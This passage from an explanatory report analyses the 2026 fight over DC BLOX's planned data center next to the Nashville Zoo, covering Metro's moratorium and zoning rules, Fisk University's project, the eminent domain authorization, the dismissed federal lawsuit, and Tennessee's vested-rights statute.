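Metro's lawyers advised that the moratorium applied even to developers with vested rights, who would have to wait but could then build under the old rules. The moratorium therefore could not settle the dispute with DC BLOX, but it stopped Metro from approving the building under the old rules while the zoo's appeal was pending. This was probably its main practical effect, because Horton's rules, once in force, were enough to stop any new application for a data center beside the zoo. DC BLOX sued in August, claiming, according to Axios, that the moratorium violated its right to equal protection.

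### What the rules mean for Fisk University

Fisk University's data center would be harder to get approved under the new rules than most people at the hearings seem to have realized. It is part of a campus master plan called "Quantum Leap", according to the Nashville Herald's *Proposed data center at Fisk University faces community pushback*. At 70,000 square feet it would be medium by area, but its 30 MW of power would make it large.

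A large data center must be in one of the two heavier industrial districts, obtain a special exception, and sit on a parcel at least half a mile from the nearest home. Fisk wants to build one on a university campus, beside a dormitory and in a neighborhood full of houses. The plan fails the distance rule by a wide margin, and rezoning would not change that.

Fisk also could not call the project an accessory data center, because it would have 14 times the permitted area and 30 times the permitted power. The planning staff worried that the accessory rules were too strict, and cited Vanderbilt University's data center as an example of what they wanted to study further. But Vanderbilt's data center serves the university itself, while Fisk hopes to improve its finances with a much bigger one.

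Mayor Freddie O'Connell had said that Fisk supported the new rules, which is odd if they forbid its project. Fisk may have expected an exception, been willing to shrink the building, or not checked the power limit. WPLN reported that the rules might not apply to Fisk's project, but did not explain why. To avoid the rules, Fisk would presumably need a vested right of its own. That looks unlikely, because *Fisk University's proposed data center sparks heated town hall in Nashville* (Oladeji, 2026) reported that Fisk's leaders were still saying at the end of June that they had made no final decision.

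That town hall was more divided than the city's hearings. Some residents objected, while others supported the project because it would help a university that was short of money, according to Axios' *What to know about Nashville's data center debate* (2026). Ramirez's *Fisk University Alumni Protest Data Center Plan* (2026) reported that state representative Justin Jones had already joined alumni and health experts in opposing the project. Black Agenda Report's *North Nashville's Reckoning* (2026), an opinion article, described the plan as the latest chapter in a century of taking land from Black residents.

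In August, Fisk's president, Agenia Walker Clark, was still defending the data center as central to the university's finances, according to ABC News' *Fisk University president defends plan to build data center* (2026). Her financial argument is stronger than DC BLOX's case for building beside the zoo, since a struggling university has few other ways to earn money from its land. But it doesn't address the fan noise neighbors would hear, and the rules apply regardless of who owns a data center or why.

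### State legislation

Tennessee could still override Metro's rules through state zoning law. Metro's lawyers compared the June text of the rules with the state's recent law on data centers' utility costs and found no conflict.

Bills that Tennessee's 2025–26 legislature had not passed died when it adjourned in spring 2026. Any data center bill pending in December 2026 would have to be an early filing for the session that opens in January 2027. Reports that House Bills 24 and 27 are such filings remain unconfirmed.

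## The land purchase, the talks and the attempt to take the site

In March 2026 the mayor's economic development staff met DC BLOX for the second time and declined to offer it incentives. The refusal may have cost the company money, but it couldn't stop the project, because a building that fits the existing zoning doesn't need a deal with the city.

By late June, the zoo and the mayor's office were both faulting DC BLOX for not talking to people before the backlash, Nashville Scene reported. The company told the Nashville Post that open dialogue was the best way to hear specific concerns, and added, "Finally, that dialogue has begun."

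The criticism of DC BLOX is fair, because the mayor's staff had advised it in February to approach the zoo. An early meeting could have led the company to look for another site before it bought this one, though it might not have won the zoo's support, since the zoo's board later rejected a much smaller project.

The mayor's office had kept quiet too, though council member Joy Styles pointed out that it had known about the project for months. Evidently nobody at Metro had told the zoo either. Economic development staff often keep companies' inquiries confidential, which may explain the silence. Still, Metro could have started writing data center rules without naming any company. Rollin Horton's bill took seven weeks from first vote to last, so a bill introduced in March could have passed by about the time the project became public, though it would probably have moved more slowly without public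 support.

### DC BLOX buys the land

DC BLOX completed the purchase on Thursday, July 16, for $23 million, according to Axios' *DC Blox closes on property near Nashville zoo*. That was ten days later than scheduled. The company's lawyer, Doug Sloan, said DC BLOX had told the zoo's leaders beforehand and had filed a new building permit application as the owner.

The seller was MarketStreet Enterprises, a Nashville firm best known for developing the Gulch, a district near downtown. It had paid about $25.94 million for the property in June 2015, according to Metro records cited by Nashville Scene. It lost about 11% over eleven years, and considerably more after inflation. The two office buildings seemed to have no tenants, which may explain why it accepted a loss.

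MarketStreet had agreed to the sale before the uproar. Its representative told Axios that the firm could not stop the purchase on its own.

DC BLOX closed on the land even though the mayor had already filed a bill to take it and the council was five days from passing rules that would not allow a data center there. But the company was under contract. A buyer who backs out usually loses at least a deposit, and the seller can sometimes sue to force the sale.

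Owning the land also helped DC BLOX's legal position. The zoo had argued that the company could not have a vested right, partly because the sale had not closed. After it closed, DC BLOX could answer that point and go to court as the landowner.

The purchase also gave DC BLOX a chance of compensation if Metro took the site, since the county had appraised the property at far more than $23 million. Podsiedlik pointed out in *The Eminent Domain Jackpot?* that the purchase could lead to a long court battle or "a very nice pay day". If DC BLOX had waited to buy, Metro would have been negotiating with MarketStreet.

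The land price was also only about 3% of the project's total cost, which DC BLOX had estimated at more than $700 million, WPLN (2026) reported. That estimate probably covers both planned buildings. The company had secured loans worth more than $1.5 billion for its data centers, plus about $240 million in financing from a BlackRock subsidiary earlier in the year. If the data center failed, DC BLOX would still own 23 acres in a growing city that it could sell or lease.

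### The talks and the memorandum

In early July, Mayor Freddie O'Connell brought DC BLOX and the zoo's leaders together for talks. A few hours before the July 7 council hearing, the company announced "productive discussions" and described the talks as collaborative. O'Connell called the company's account "divorced from reality", according to WPLN, and thought the timing suggested an attempt to disrupt that night's votes.

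He gave NewsChannel 5 a different reason for the meeting, saying that three parties were interested in the property and Metro intended to acquire it. DC BLOX stood by its description and said it had learned more about the zoo's concerns and offered a smaller project, perhaps elsewhere on the site, as a compromise. Rick Schwartz, the zoo's chief executive, also disputed the company's account.

DC BLOX and O'Connell disagreed about the purpose of the meeting. The company treated it as a negotiation over how to build the data center, while O'Connell was competing to acquire the land.

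By July 21 the company had removed the larger second building from the site plan on its website, according to NewsChannel 5's *DC Blox still 'working through the size and scope of the project'*.

In the memorandum of understanding, DC BLOX offered to drop the 40 MW expansion and give the zoo part of the property for future development, zoo spokesperson Leah Trice said in a statement quoted by Nashville Scene. In return, the company would have built the smaller, 10 MW data center. Nashville Scene could not reach DC BLOX for comment, so this account of the terms comes only from the zoo.

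The zoo has no power to approve a building, so its signature would have been valuable to DC BLOX mainly as a promise to stop opposing the project. That promise could have included withdrawing the zoo's zoning appeal, though the zoo's summary doesn't mention that. The zoo could not have called off Courtney Johnston's separate appeal, the moratorium or the mayor's bill, but politicians would have found it much harder to keep fighting for the zoo after it had settled.

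The zoo's board met on Thursday, July 23, and unanimously refused. Schwartz said the zoo would not abandon its 563,000 supporters or its 3,000 animals, and that a data center so close to vulnerable species, schools and neighborhoods "has not been proven safe". He also cited the developer's lack of transparency, according to TechRadar's *Nashville will use 'eminent domain' to block a $700 million data center*.

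TechRadar reported that Schwartz was less concerned about decibels than about a continuous tone that animals would feel as vibration, with no relief at night. Dropping the expansion would not have resolved this concern, because a 10 MW data center also runs all night. The gift of land might have put the machinery farther from the clouded leopards, depending on which part of the site the zoo received.

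By refusing, the zoo risked ending up with a data center next door, no extra land and no agreement ruling out the expansion if DC BLOX later won the right to build under the old rules. But two days before the board met, the council had passed the new rules and the moratorium and advanced the plan to take the land, so the zoo had good reason to think it could do better by waiting. The zoo had also used its petition to ask half a million people to help stop the data center, so the board would have found it hard to sign a document accepting it.

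### How a city takes land in Tennessee

The federal and state constitutions allow eminent domain only for public use and with compensation to the owner. In Nashville, the process starts when the Metro Council passes an ordinance authorizing Metro to acquire a particular property. Metro then has the land appraised and makes the owner an offer. If they agree on a price, the process ends in an ordinary sale.

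If Metro and the owner don't agree, Metro can file a condemnation petition in court that describes the land and the intended public use. Metro deposits the amount it considers fair, and the owner has a limited time to contest Metro's right to take the land.

A judge decides whether the use is public. Tennessee narrowed its definition of public use in 2006, the year after the US Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take homes for private redevelopment in *Kelo v. City of New London*. City offices count as a public use in Tennessee, but jobs and tax revenue from private development generally do not. Courts tend to defer to the city on the separate question of whether it needs this particular land, unless it acted arbitrarily or in bad faith.

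If the judge allows the taking, Metro can get possession while the price is still in dispute. A jury can set the price. The owner is owed the land's market value at the time of the taking, which depends on its current use and the other uses it is suited to. If the award is higher than the deposit, Metro must pay the difference. If the court finds that the taking is not for a public use, or if Metro abandons the case, Metro may have to pay the owner's legal costs.

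### The mayor's bill and the council's votes

O'Connell announced his bill on June 29, while MarketStreet still owned the site. The bill authorizes Metro to acquire full ownership "through negotiation or condemnation for office, warehouse, training and other uses", according to its title as given in The Pamphleteer's *BL2026-1489* (2026). WPLN reported that O'Connell said Metro was short of office space in South Nashville. The ordinance links the need to the planned closure of Metro's Southeast office complex, according to Baxtel.

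The bill passed its first reading by voice vote on July 7 and its second by 27 to 3 on July 21, with five members abstaining. Johnston, whose district includes the site, abstained on July 21 but voted yes on August 4, when the bill passed its third reading 27 to 5. Some reports date the third-reading vote August 5 because the meeting ran past midnight. Brandon Taylor voted yes in July and no in August.

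Council member Quin Evans Segall, who had voted no in July, added an amendment requiring Metro to show the council an appraisal and to wait at least three weeks after the vote, until August 25, before proceeding. The council could revoke its authorization if it didn't like the price, WPLN reported.

TechRadar called the vote the most aggressive move yet by an American city against a data center project. Eminent domain more often helps such projects. TechRadar cited Georgia Power, which recently acquired 30 homes to connect a power plant to a substation as data centers increase the state's demand for electricity.

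But the council had only given Metro permission to acquire the land. "We were not directing it, we were authorizing it," Johnston told Hauser in *The data center debate isn't over*. She thought many people had mistaken the bill for a solution, when it could be the start of a long and arduous process. The mayor's office also said the vote gave Metro an option, and that price talks had not begun. If talks failed, Metro could go to court or abandon the purchase to save taxpayers money, according to *Metro Council approves eminent domain to acquire land near Nashville Zoo*, a NewsChannel 5 report.

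Metro does not appear to have filed a condemnation case by early December, and DC BLOX still owned the land. The Board of Zoning Appeals' decision on December 3 gave Metro less reason to buy it, because the new rules would keep a data center off the site at no cost. DC BLOX can challenge that decision in court, as Elliott noted in *Data center planned for Nashville Zoo area faces setback*, so the authorization is still a useful fallback for Metro.

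### What the land might cost taxpayers

The county assessor valued the property at about $37 million in 2025, Axios (2026) reported. Before the final vote, Johnston gave the exact figure, $37,400,600, and told colleagues it was the least Metro would pay.

A tax appraisal is not normally a legal minimum price, and Podsiedlik noted that market value can differ from both the appraisal and the purchase price. A recent sale between a willing buyer and a willing seller is usually better evidence of market value, because assessors value many properties at once and can easily miss a problem such as two empty office buildings. MarketStreet, an experienced local developer, had just sold this property for 39% less than the assessor's figure, so it was probably worth less than its appraisal.

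DC BLOX could argue for a higher price because it had an agreement with the power utility for 15 MW, and land where a data center can be built and powered is often worth more than ordinary office land. That argument depends on the company being allowed to build a data center there, so the December zoning decision weakens it. The company could reply that Metro should not profit from rules it adopted while trying to take the land.

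The final amount could also be far above Metro's offer. Metro used eminent domain to acquire land for the Music City Center, its downtown convention center. One owner, Tower Investments, went to court and won more than twice Metro's offer, according to Axios' *Metro in negotiations to purchase land for East Bank Boulevard* (2026). The table shows what DC BLOX would gain at three possible prices, before its legal and holding costs.

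| Price Metro pays | Basis | DC BLOX's gain over its purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| $23 million | The July sale | None |
| $37.4 million | The assessor's valuation | $14.4 million (63%) |
| More than $46 million | A $23 million offer that a court more than doubles, as in the Tower case | More than $23 million (over 100%) |

At the middle price, the land would cost a little over $50 for each resident of Davidson County. Metro says it needs offices, and the purchase would include two office buildings. But the buildings date from the mid-1980s and might need expensive work. Metro would also give up the property tax on the site, because public land is exempt.

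The price is hard to justify if the only purpose is to protect the zoo, particularly now that the zoning rules may already protect it. It is easier to defend if Metro would otherwise have to buy or rent similar space nearby. To judge that, the council would need to see an appraisal of the site and compare it with other properties.

### Public use or pretext

Sloan objected to the mayor's plan as soon as it became public. "Metro has not identified a lawful public use," he told Axios (2026), adding that using condemnation to stop a lawful private sale raised serious questions under Tennessee law. The bill's list of uses answered the first complaint but did not settle whether those uses were the real reason for the taking.

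O'Connell's statements are the best evidence that they were not. When he announced the bill, he said he had heard from neighbors, families and zoo supporters and shared their concerns "about the proposed use of this property", according to NewsChannel 5's *Nashville mayor moves to use eminent domain to block data center*. He also said in a statement to Axios that Metro had "a legitimate need for this property". A week after the council authorized the taking, DC BLOX sued over the new rules and the moratorium, and its complaint cited public comments by O'Connell and Johnston as evidence that Metro had singled out the company, according to the Nashville Banner's *DC Blox sues Metro over new regulations delaying data center*. The company could use the same kind of evidence to fight a condemnation.

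The timing also helps DC BLOX. The mayor's staff knew of the company's plans in February, but Metro did not publicly show interest in buying the land until more than half a million people had signed the petition.

Baxtel compares the case with one in Nahant, Massachusetts, where the town tried to take land from Northeastern University, stating conservation as its purpose. In 2024 a court threw out the taking after finding that the town's main purpose was to stop the university from expanding. The ruling does not bind Tennessee courts, but it shows that a court may reject a taking even when the stated public use is legitimate.

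Nashville has a better case than Nahant in one respect, because its stated purpose is easier to distinguish from blocking development. Nahant said it wanted to keep land as it was, which looks much the same as stopping someone from building on it, the purpose the court rejected. Metro says it would put employees in offices, which it would have to do somewhere once the Southeast complex closes.

Metro also plans to use the land itself, which avoids the most common objection to eminent domain, that the government is taking land for a private company. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, raised that objection when Nashville's redevelopment agency tried in 2008 to take a small country music recording and publishing business on Music Row so that a Houston developer could build offices there. The same objection could arise if Metro took the Grassmere site and then passed it to the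 zoo. The zoo said in June that it hoped the city's parks department would be involved in the discussions.

A judge would probably accept city offices as a public use, so DC BLOX would have to show bad faith. Metro's best defense would be records from before May showing that it was already looking for office space in that part of the city. Its claim to need offices will also look more sincere if it still buys the land while the zoning rules block the data center. If it instead loses interest and files a petition only after a court lets DC BLOX build, the company will have a much stronger case that the offices were an excuse.

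## The federal lawsuit over the moratorium

DC BLOX sued Metro in federal court in Nashville on August 11, 2026, a week after the council authorized the city to take the company's land. Axios reported that Metro had stopped processing DC BLOX's demolition, grading and building permits. An owner usually can't contest a condemnation until the city files the case, but the moratorium was already holding up the project, so DC BLOX could challenge the moratorium right away.

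### What DC BLOX claimed

The suit made nine claims, according to *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied* (Byrom, 2026), a short item on a local radio station's website. Press reports describe the main arguments but do not list all nine claims. DC BLOX argued that it had a vested right to build under the old zoning and that Metro had violated the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. Techstrong.it, a technology news site, described the constitutional arguments as due process and equal protection claims.

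The Fourteenth Amendment bars state and local governments from depriving anyone, including a company, of property without due process. This usually requires giving the owner notice and a fair hearing. Courts also use the clause to strike down completely arbitrary decisions, even if the procedure was fair. DC BLOX would have trouble arguing that Metro owed it a separate hearing before passing the moratorium, because a legislature doesn't have to give one to each owner affected by a general law. The council had also held a seven-hour public hearing.

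The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes property by eminent domain, so DC BLOX probably also claimed a taking. Metro had not yet taken the land, so the company would have had to argue that the moratorium or the new rules had the same effect. Courts rarely accept this argument about a temporary pause. In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that moratoriums totaling 32 months around Lake Tahoe were not automatically a taking, and Nashville's lasted a little over four months.

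DC BLOX asked the court to declare the new data center ordinances unlawful, stop Metro from enforcing them, order Metro to resume work on the company's permits, and award damages. An order to resume work could have changed the outcome of the dispute, because the zoning administrator had already accepted the data center under the old rules and Metro might have issued a building permit before the Board of Zoning Appeals heard the zoo's case.

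The order would probably have helped only the first building, whose floor plans Metro had received in July. Techstrong.it reported that DC BLOX still planned two data centers, although the company had removed the second from the site plan on its website.

The Nashville Banner reported that DC BLOX argued Metro changed the rules after the company had "secured the necessary permits". This seems inconsistent with the company's request that Metro resume processing its permits, but the phrase may refer to the zoning administrator's early decision that the use was acceptable.

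DC BLOX also repeated its argument that Asurion had already run a data center on the site. Nashville Scene found it unclear what kind of data storage Asurion had there. The earlier use could matter legally because Tennessee protects some existing businesses when zoning changes and in certain cases lets them rebuild, but the argument would be weak if Asurion had only a server room.

### Whether Metro singled out DC BLOX

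The equal protection clause, also in the Fourteenth Amendment, requires governments to treat people in similar situations alike. Most cases under the clause involve a group, but a single owner can also sue. In 2000 the Supreme Court allowed a suit by Grace Olech, an Illinois homeowner whose village wanted a 33-foot strip of her land in exchange for a water connection but asked her neighbors for only 15 feet.

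An owner in Olech's position must show that the government deliberately treated her differently from others in a similar situation for no rational reason. In the federal courts that cover Tennessee, she can also win by showing that it acted out of ill will. These tests are hard for a developer to meet, because a city can usually find a reason related to noise, traffic or neighbors.

In its complaint, DC BLOX cited unusually direct evidence that Metro meant to stop its project. The company alleged that Wally Dietz, then Metro's legal director, said in a phone call on June 12, the day after the first packed public hearing, that Metro would "do whatever it could" to keep anyone from developing the project. DC BLOX also cited the public comments by O'Connell and Johnston and accused the council of using "every tool" against it.

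If Dietz said this, it is good evidence of purpose but weaker evidence of ill will. A city may oppose a project because it thinks the location is bad, and its lawyer may promise to use every lawful means to stop it. O'Connell and Johnston had both talked about the zoo and its neighbors, so Metro can point to a rational reason. The moratorium also covered every data center in the county, as DC BLOX acknowledged in writing of "prohibitive language against all data centers".

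The company's better argument was that Metro applied the moratorium unevenly. DC BLOX alleged that Metro froze its permits but kept processing another data center's application that was pending when the moratorium began. If this is true, DC BLOX could reasonably ask Metro to explain the exception.

Press accounts of the suit do not name the other project. It seems unlikely to be Fisk University's data center, because the university's leaders said at the end of June that they still had not made a final decision. The Metro Planning Commission's staff counted one data center under construction in the county in June. That project is a better candidate, because builders often need more permits as work proceeds, but this is a guess.

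Identifying the other project would show how similar the two cases were. A half-finished building with most of its permits is in a different position from a plan to replace two offices. But if the other applicant had also filed plans and was waiting for a first building permit, Metro would have much more trouble explaining why it treated the two projects differently.

Tyler Yarbro, who had succeeded Dietz as legal director, said Metro was confident it had acted lawfully and was preparing to defend the case, Techstrong.it reported. In that statement, she did not explain the other application. Even if DC BLOX proved unequal treatment, Metro could try to fix it by freezing the other project too, which would not get the company's data center built.

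DC BLOX may have had a narrower complaint about its demolition permit. It was unclear whether the moratorium covered demolition, and tearing down two empty offices is not the same as building a data center. If Metro was still issuing demolition permits to other owners of old offices, DC BLOX could compare itself with them instead of with another data center. But a demolition permit alone would not have allowed the company to build its data center.

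### The October ruling

A federal judge denied the company's request for a preliminary injunction and dismissed the suit, according to reports on October 7 and 8. A preliminary injunction is a temporary order that protects one side while a case continues. Before granting one, a judge weighs how likely that side is to win, whether it would suffer harm that money couldn't repair without the order, how the order would affect others, and the public interest.

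Because the judge was dismissing DC BLOX's claims, the company could hardly show that it was likely to win on them. Its harm was also mostly the cost of delay, which a court can often compensate with damages, and the moratorium had only 55 days left. The denial kept the permits frozen until December 1, two days before the Board of Zoning Appeals ruled. This was probably the most valuable part of the decision for the zoo.

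The judge dismissed the suit without prejudice, so DC BLOX could file again, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. One reason was that the company had been inconsistent about the type of property interest it was asserting. Byrom similarly reported that the claims were too unclear about which rights Metro had taken away.

A due process claim can't succeed without an answer to this question. The Constitution protects property from unfair government action but doesn't define property, so courts look mainly to state law. The leading case is *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which a Wisconsin university declined to rehire an assistant professor after his one-year contract ended. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no property interest in the job because he only hoped to keep it, and no rule or contract entitled him to. Midpage's page on *Infinium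 Builders LLC v. Metropolitan Government of Nashville & Davidson County* (2025), another builder's suit against Metro in the same federal district, lists *Roth* among the case's authorities on due process and property interests.

DC BLOX could have claimed several kinds of property, each with its own difficulty. The table lists the likeliest, not the judge's own analysis.

| Possible property interest | Main difficulty |
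|---|---|
| The land, which DC BLOX bought on July 16 | The company still owned it, and ownership does not include a right to every use |
| The contract to buy the land, before July 16 | The sale went through |
| A building permit | Metro had not issued one |
| A right to build under the old zoning | Metro disputed that this right had vested |

If DC BLOX already had a right to build, the main question is whether Metro took that right away unlawfully. If the company had only applied for a permit, it must first show that Metro was obliged to grant one. An applicant has a much stronger claim when officials must approve any plan that meets the written requirements than when they can use their own judgment.

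The right to build under the old zoning is probably the company's best choice, because it concerns what DC BLOX actually lost in July. That right rests on Tennessee's Vested Property Rights Act of 2014, which the legislature passed partly to "secure the reasonable expectations of landowners", according to Metro Nashville's *Resolution No. RS2014-1330* (2014). A state law like this can turn an expectation into the entitlement *Roth* requires, if the developer meets the law's conditions.

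DC BLOX clarified its position on December 3, when its lawyer told the zoning board that the company was claiming a vested right in the zoning, not asking for a building permit, according to Focal News' *Metro Zoning Board Rejects DC BLOX Data Center Near Nashville Zoo* (2026). The board unanimously rejected the claim, so it is harder for the company to use that claim in federal court unless a state court overturns the decision.

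A different developer had more success with a due process claim against Metro. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*, SW Nashville EB Owner wanted to build on an uninhabited parcel and sued Metro, alleging that it refused to process the company's permit application normally. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, ruled that the company's due process and takings claims were ready for a court to hear and reversed their dismissal.

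That ruling could help DC BLOX answer an argument that it sued too early, before Metro had finally refused a permit. It would not help with the problem the judge raised in October, because DC BLOX must still identify property that the city took, even if its claim is ready for a court. The pause also had a fixed end date, which made it less like a refusal.

### How much of the suit survived

Reports differ on how many claims the judge dismissed. Byrom reported that the judge dismissed three of the nine claims and gave DC BLOX 21 days to explain those three more clearly. Akers reported in Nashville Scene that the court had "largely dismissed" the suit, which doesn't fit a ruling that left six claims in place. Law360 described the whole suit as dismissed.

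The judge may have dismissed most or all of the suit but allowed the company to rewrite only three claims within 21 days. Byrom's item is a few sentences long and refers readers to a report by the TV station WSMV, so Byrom could easily have merged the two points. The three claims might be the ones that depend on a property interest, such as due process and takings. An equal protection claim doesn't depend on a property interest, so the judge would have needed another reason to dismiss it.

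The Nashville Post's version of Akers' story calls the opinion "scathing" and says the judge found that DC BLOX lacked legal backing for its claims. That suggests the judge saw problems with the suit beyond unclear writing. But the judge dismissed it without prejudice, which left DC BLOX free to make a better case and was not a final ruling that the company has no rights.

### The hearing on December 1

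If the 21 days ran from October 7, DC BLOX had until October 28 to file a revised complaint. The next known step was set for December 1, the day the moratorium ended, when a federal judge would hear arguments in the company's "appeal" of the dismissed lawsuit, according to Focal News.

The hearing described as an "appeal" was probably held in the same trial court that had dismissed the case. It took place before one judge, less than eight weeks after the dismissal. An appeal would go to the Sixth Circuit in Cincinnati, where three judges normally hear a case, usually many months after the ruling. DC BLOX had probably filed an amended complaint, and the judge may have been hearing a new request for an injunction or another motion by Metro to dismiss.

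A company can appeal the denial of a preliminary injunction without waiting for the rest of its case to finish. But the moratorium was about to expire, so an appeal over whether to suspend it would have been of little use.

The result of the hearing was still unclear in early December. Focal News mentioned no federal ruling in its December 4 report on the zoning decision, and said only that the company was evaluating its next steps, according to its lawyer.

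Because the moratorium has ended, a judge could dismiss DC BLOX's challenge to it as moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer make a practical difference. That reasoning does not apply to the company's challenge to the permanent zoning rules.

Its request for damages could also keep the dispute over the moratorium from becoming moot. In an earlier case, Consolidated Waste Systems had leased land for a landfill, with an option to buy it, and Metro then changed its zoning in a way that ruled out the landfill. The company sued Metro, and a Tennessee state court wrote that a viable claim for damages can keep a challenge to a law from becoming moot after the law changes. That reasoning would also fit a law that has expired, but a Tennessee court's opinion does not bind a federal judge on this question.

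DC BLOX would still have to prove that it lost money because of the moratorium. If it had a vested right, Metro delayed a lawful project by more than four months, and the company could try to recover interest and other costs. If it had no such right, the new rules would have blocked the data center anyway, so the moratorium delayed nothing the company was entitled to build.

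## The zoning appeal that went against DC BLOX

The federal court's October ruling did not decide whether DC BLOX had a vested right to build under the old zoning. Metro's Board of Zoning Appeals considered that question on December 3, when it heard appeals from Courtney Johnston (case 2026-115) and the Nashville Zoo (case 2026-116).

Both appeals began in June as a dispute over whether a data center is an office. Metro had no data center rules then, so if the board had heard the appeals that month, it could have ruled only on that question. By December the new rules were in force, and the question mattered less than the date DC BLOX had acquired any rights.

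### What DC BLOX filed and what Metro approved

Zoning administrator Joel Hargis (Joey in some reports) explained his decisions in a letter to the board on November 10. According to Focal News, he first treated the project as an office after conceptual discussions with DC BLOX in March. He began treating it as a warehouse after receiving the company's floor plans on July 17.

The Pamphleteer gives a slightly different history, in which officials first classified the data center as warehousing and had switched to "General Office" by the time Johnston appealed. If both accounts are right, Hargis returned to Metro's original classification. Johnston argued that the building's main purpose was to run servers, cooling systems and generators, which isn't office work. The July change was more or less a concession of this point, but it didn't help her, because the district allows warehouses too.

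Metro had almost certainly not issued a building permit by June, though some reports that month gave the impression that it had. News Channel 5's *Nashville residents rally against data centers while Metro Council weighs a moratorium* described the zoo's appeal as an attempt to overturn "the permits already approved". Bill Herbert, who represented the zoo, told the board in December that there was no building permit, and DC BLOX's lawyer, Doug Sloan, answered that the company wasn't relying on one. By June, Hargis had approved the use, accepting that the zoning allowed a data center there, and reporters could easily have mistaken that for a permit. The zoo said in June that Metro had not approved most of the permits, so Metro may have approved a minor one, but no report identifies it.

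DC BLOX seems to have applied for a building permit at least twice. WPLN News (2026) reported in early July that the company had filed an application a few weeks earlier, when MarketStreet Enterprises still owned the land. Sloan said DC BLOX filed a new one after it bought the site on July 16. The company had also submitted a site plan, which Herbert said Metro rejected in June.

| Date in 2026 | What DC BLOX did | What Metro did |
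|---|---|---|
| March | Described the project in conceptual discussions | Hargis classed it as an office |
| By June | Submitted a site plan | Rejected the plan in June, according to Herbert |
| About June | Applied for a building permit before owning the land | Issued no building permit |
| July 16–17 | Bought the site, applied again as owner and sent floor plans | Hargis changed the category to warehouse |
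| July 21 | Had an application pending | The council passed the new rules and the moratorium |

The July application is the company's strongest, because DC BLOX owned the land by then and had supplied floor plans. It reached Metro only four days before the council's final vote. The Nashville Focal reported that Metro's codes department said at some point that an application was complete, but it is unclear whether the department meant this one or an earlier one.

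### How Tennessee came to protect applicants

Tennessee developers used to have little protection from new rules. According to *Vested Property Rights* (2025), the state's Court of Appeals required an issued building permit "plus substantial construction and/or expenditures" before a developer had a vested right to build under existing rules. The developer of a planned neighborhood had not met that test for its seventh phase, so it had to follow newer road standards.

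The Vested Property Rights Act of 2014 gave developers more protection. It froze the rules once a local government issued a building permit or approved a development plan, even if work had not started. But Mercatus Center's *How to Streamline Housing Permitting in Tennessee* points out that a developer could still wait a long time for a decision, and opponents could use that time to press for new rules.

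The Tennessee Supreme Court had already decided a well-known Nashville case about that gap, *Harding Academy v. Metropolitan Government of Nashville & Davidson County* (2007). Metro issued Harding Academy nine demolition permits, then revoked them two days later because somebody had already applied to change the zoning. Metro relied on the "pending ordinance doctrine", which lets a city judge an application by a rule it is still considering.

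The Tennessee General Assembly rejected the doctrine by name in *Public Chapter No. 453* (2023), declaring that property owners should expect a permit application to be "judged on the law in effect at the time of application". This took away an argument that would have helped Metro in 2026, because Rollin Horton's data center bill had passed its first vote on June 2 and was pending when DC BLOX submitted its floor plans.

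Two years later, the legislature amended the law so that a developer's right vests when the developer submits a plan or building permit application, instead of when the local government approves it. The governor signed the amendment on May 9, 2025, and it took effect that July, according to Plural Policy's *SB 1313* (2025).

Leah Trice, the zoo's spokesperson, said in June 2026 that a right vests on approval under section 13-4-310 of the Tennessee Code. That was a fair summary of the section's older wording, which an earlier opinion published by Tennessee Courts quotes in a dispute over energy standards for buildings. Her statement was about a year out of date for development plans, but the amended section is confusing about building permits, so she may still have been right about those.

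### What the amended statute requires

Amy Brooks, Knoxville's planning director, reproduced the amended section in a memo to her planning commission. As Brooks (2025), in *Vested Rights Amendments*, sets it out, a right can arise when a developer submits any of these:

- a preliminary development plan
- a final development plan, if the local rules don't call for a preliminary one
- a building permit application, if the building doesn't first need an approved preliminary plan

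The date of submission is the day the applicant files a complete application. A developer can lock in the old rules only if the plan or permit "substantially complies" with local development rules.

The statute leaves it to each local government to define substantial compliance. Stephanie O'Hara, a legal consultant who advises Tennessee cities, drafted a sample definition in *Defining “Substantial Compliance” for the Purposes of Tennessee Code Annotated § 13-3-413* (2025). Her memo concerns a parallel section of the code with the same 2025 changes. Under her definition, an application must include every required document and conform to the zoning ordinance. It can contain minor technical errors, but not defects that prevent a meaningful review. Knoxville's proposed definition also rules out any project that needs a variance, which is permission to depart from a zoning rule.

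It is unclear whether Metro has adopted a definition. If it has not, the statute's generous default applies, and a right vests when the developer submits any plan, drawing or sketch substantially similar to the development plans the statute describes.

Johnston told Focal News that under Hargis's reasoning a developer "could draw a snowman on a piece of paper" and claim a vested right. Her worry about incomplete applications is reasonable, particularly because the city has not defined substantial compliance. But such a drawing would fail even the default test, because a final development plan must describe the use, its intensity and how utilities and roads would serve the site.

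Protection for a building permit application lasts three years from submission. Once the local government issues the permit, a separate period of protection lasts as long as the permit, and for at least three years after any appeals end. Protection for a development plan also lasts three years, with two more if the developer obtains final approval and the necessary permits and starts preparing the site within the first three. The total can reach 10 years for an ordinary project and 15 for one built in phases.

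Later phases of a project keep the rules that applied to the first, so a vested plan for the whole 50 MW campus might have protected DC BLOX's second building as well. But the floor plans that Hargis received in July were for the first building only.

### Where the statute conflicts with itself

The legislature changed "approval" to "submission" in some parts of the section and left approval or issuance in others. The table shows the parts that matter most for DC BLOX.

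| Part of section 13-4-310 | Effect | Side it helps |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | A right arises on submission of a plan or building permit application | DC BLOX |
| (b)(2) | No right arises without substantial compliance | The zoo, if the application had a serious defect |
| (b)(3) and (f) | For a building permit, the rules that stay in force are those on the date of approval or issuance | The zoo |
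| (c) | The three-year period for a building permit application starts on submission | DC BLOX |
| (g)(3) and (j) | The protection covers development described in an approved plan or a building permit, and (j) refers to an issued one | The zoo |
| (k)(6) | A "final development plan" is one that the local government has approved | The zoo |

Read literally, (b)(1) and (b)(3) give a building permit applicant a right that starts on the day of filing but covers only the rules in force when the city later approves the permit. That right would be almost worthless, because the city could change the rules in between. The definition of a final development plan has a similar problem, because a developer can hardly submit a plan that the city has already approved.

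One way to reconcile the two is to treat the right as provisional. The developer would gain the right by filing an application, the city would have to review it under the rules in force that day, and the right would become secure once the city issued the permit. This would give the 2025 amendment some effect without protecting applications that deserve to fail. No Tennessee appellate court appears to have interpreted the new wording yet.

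### Hargis's defense of the old rules

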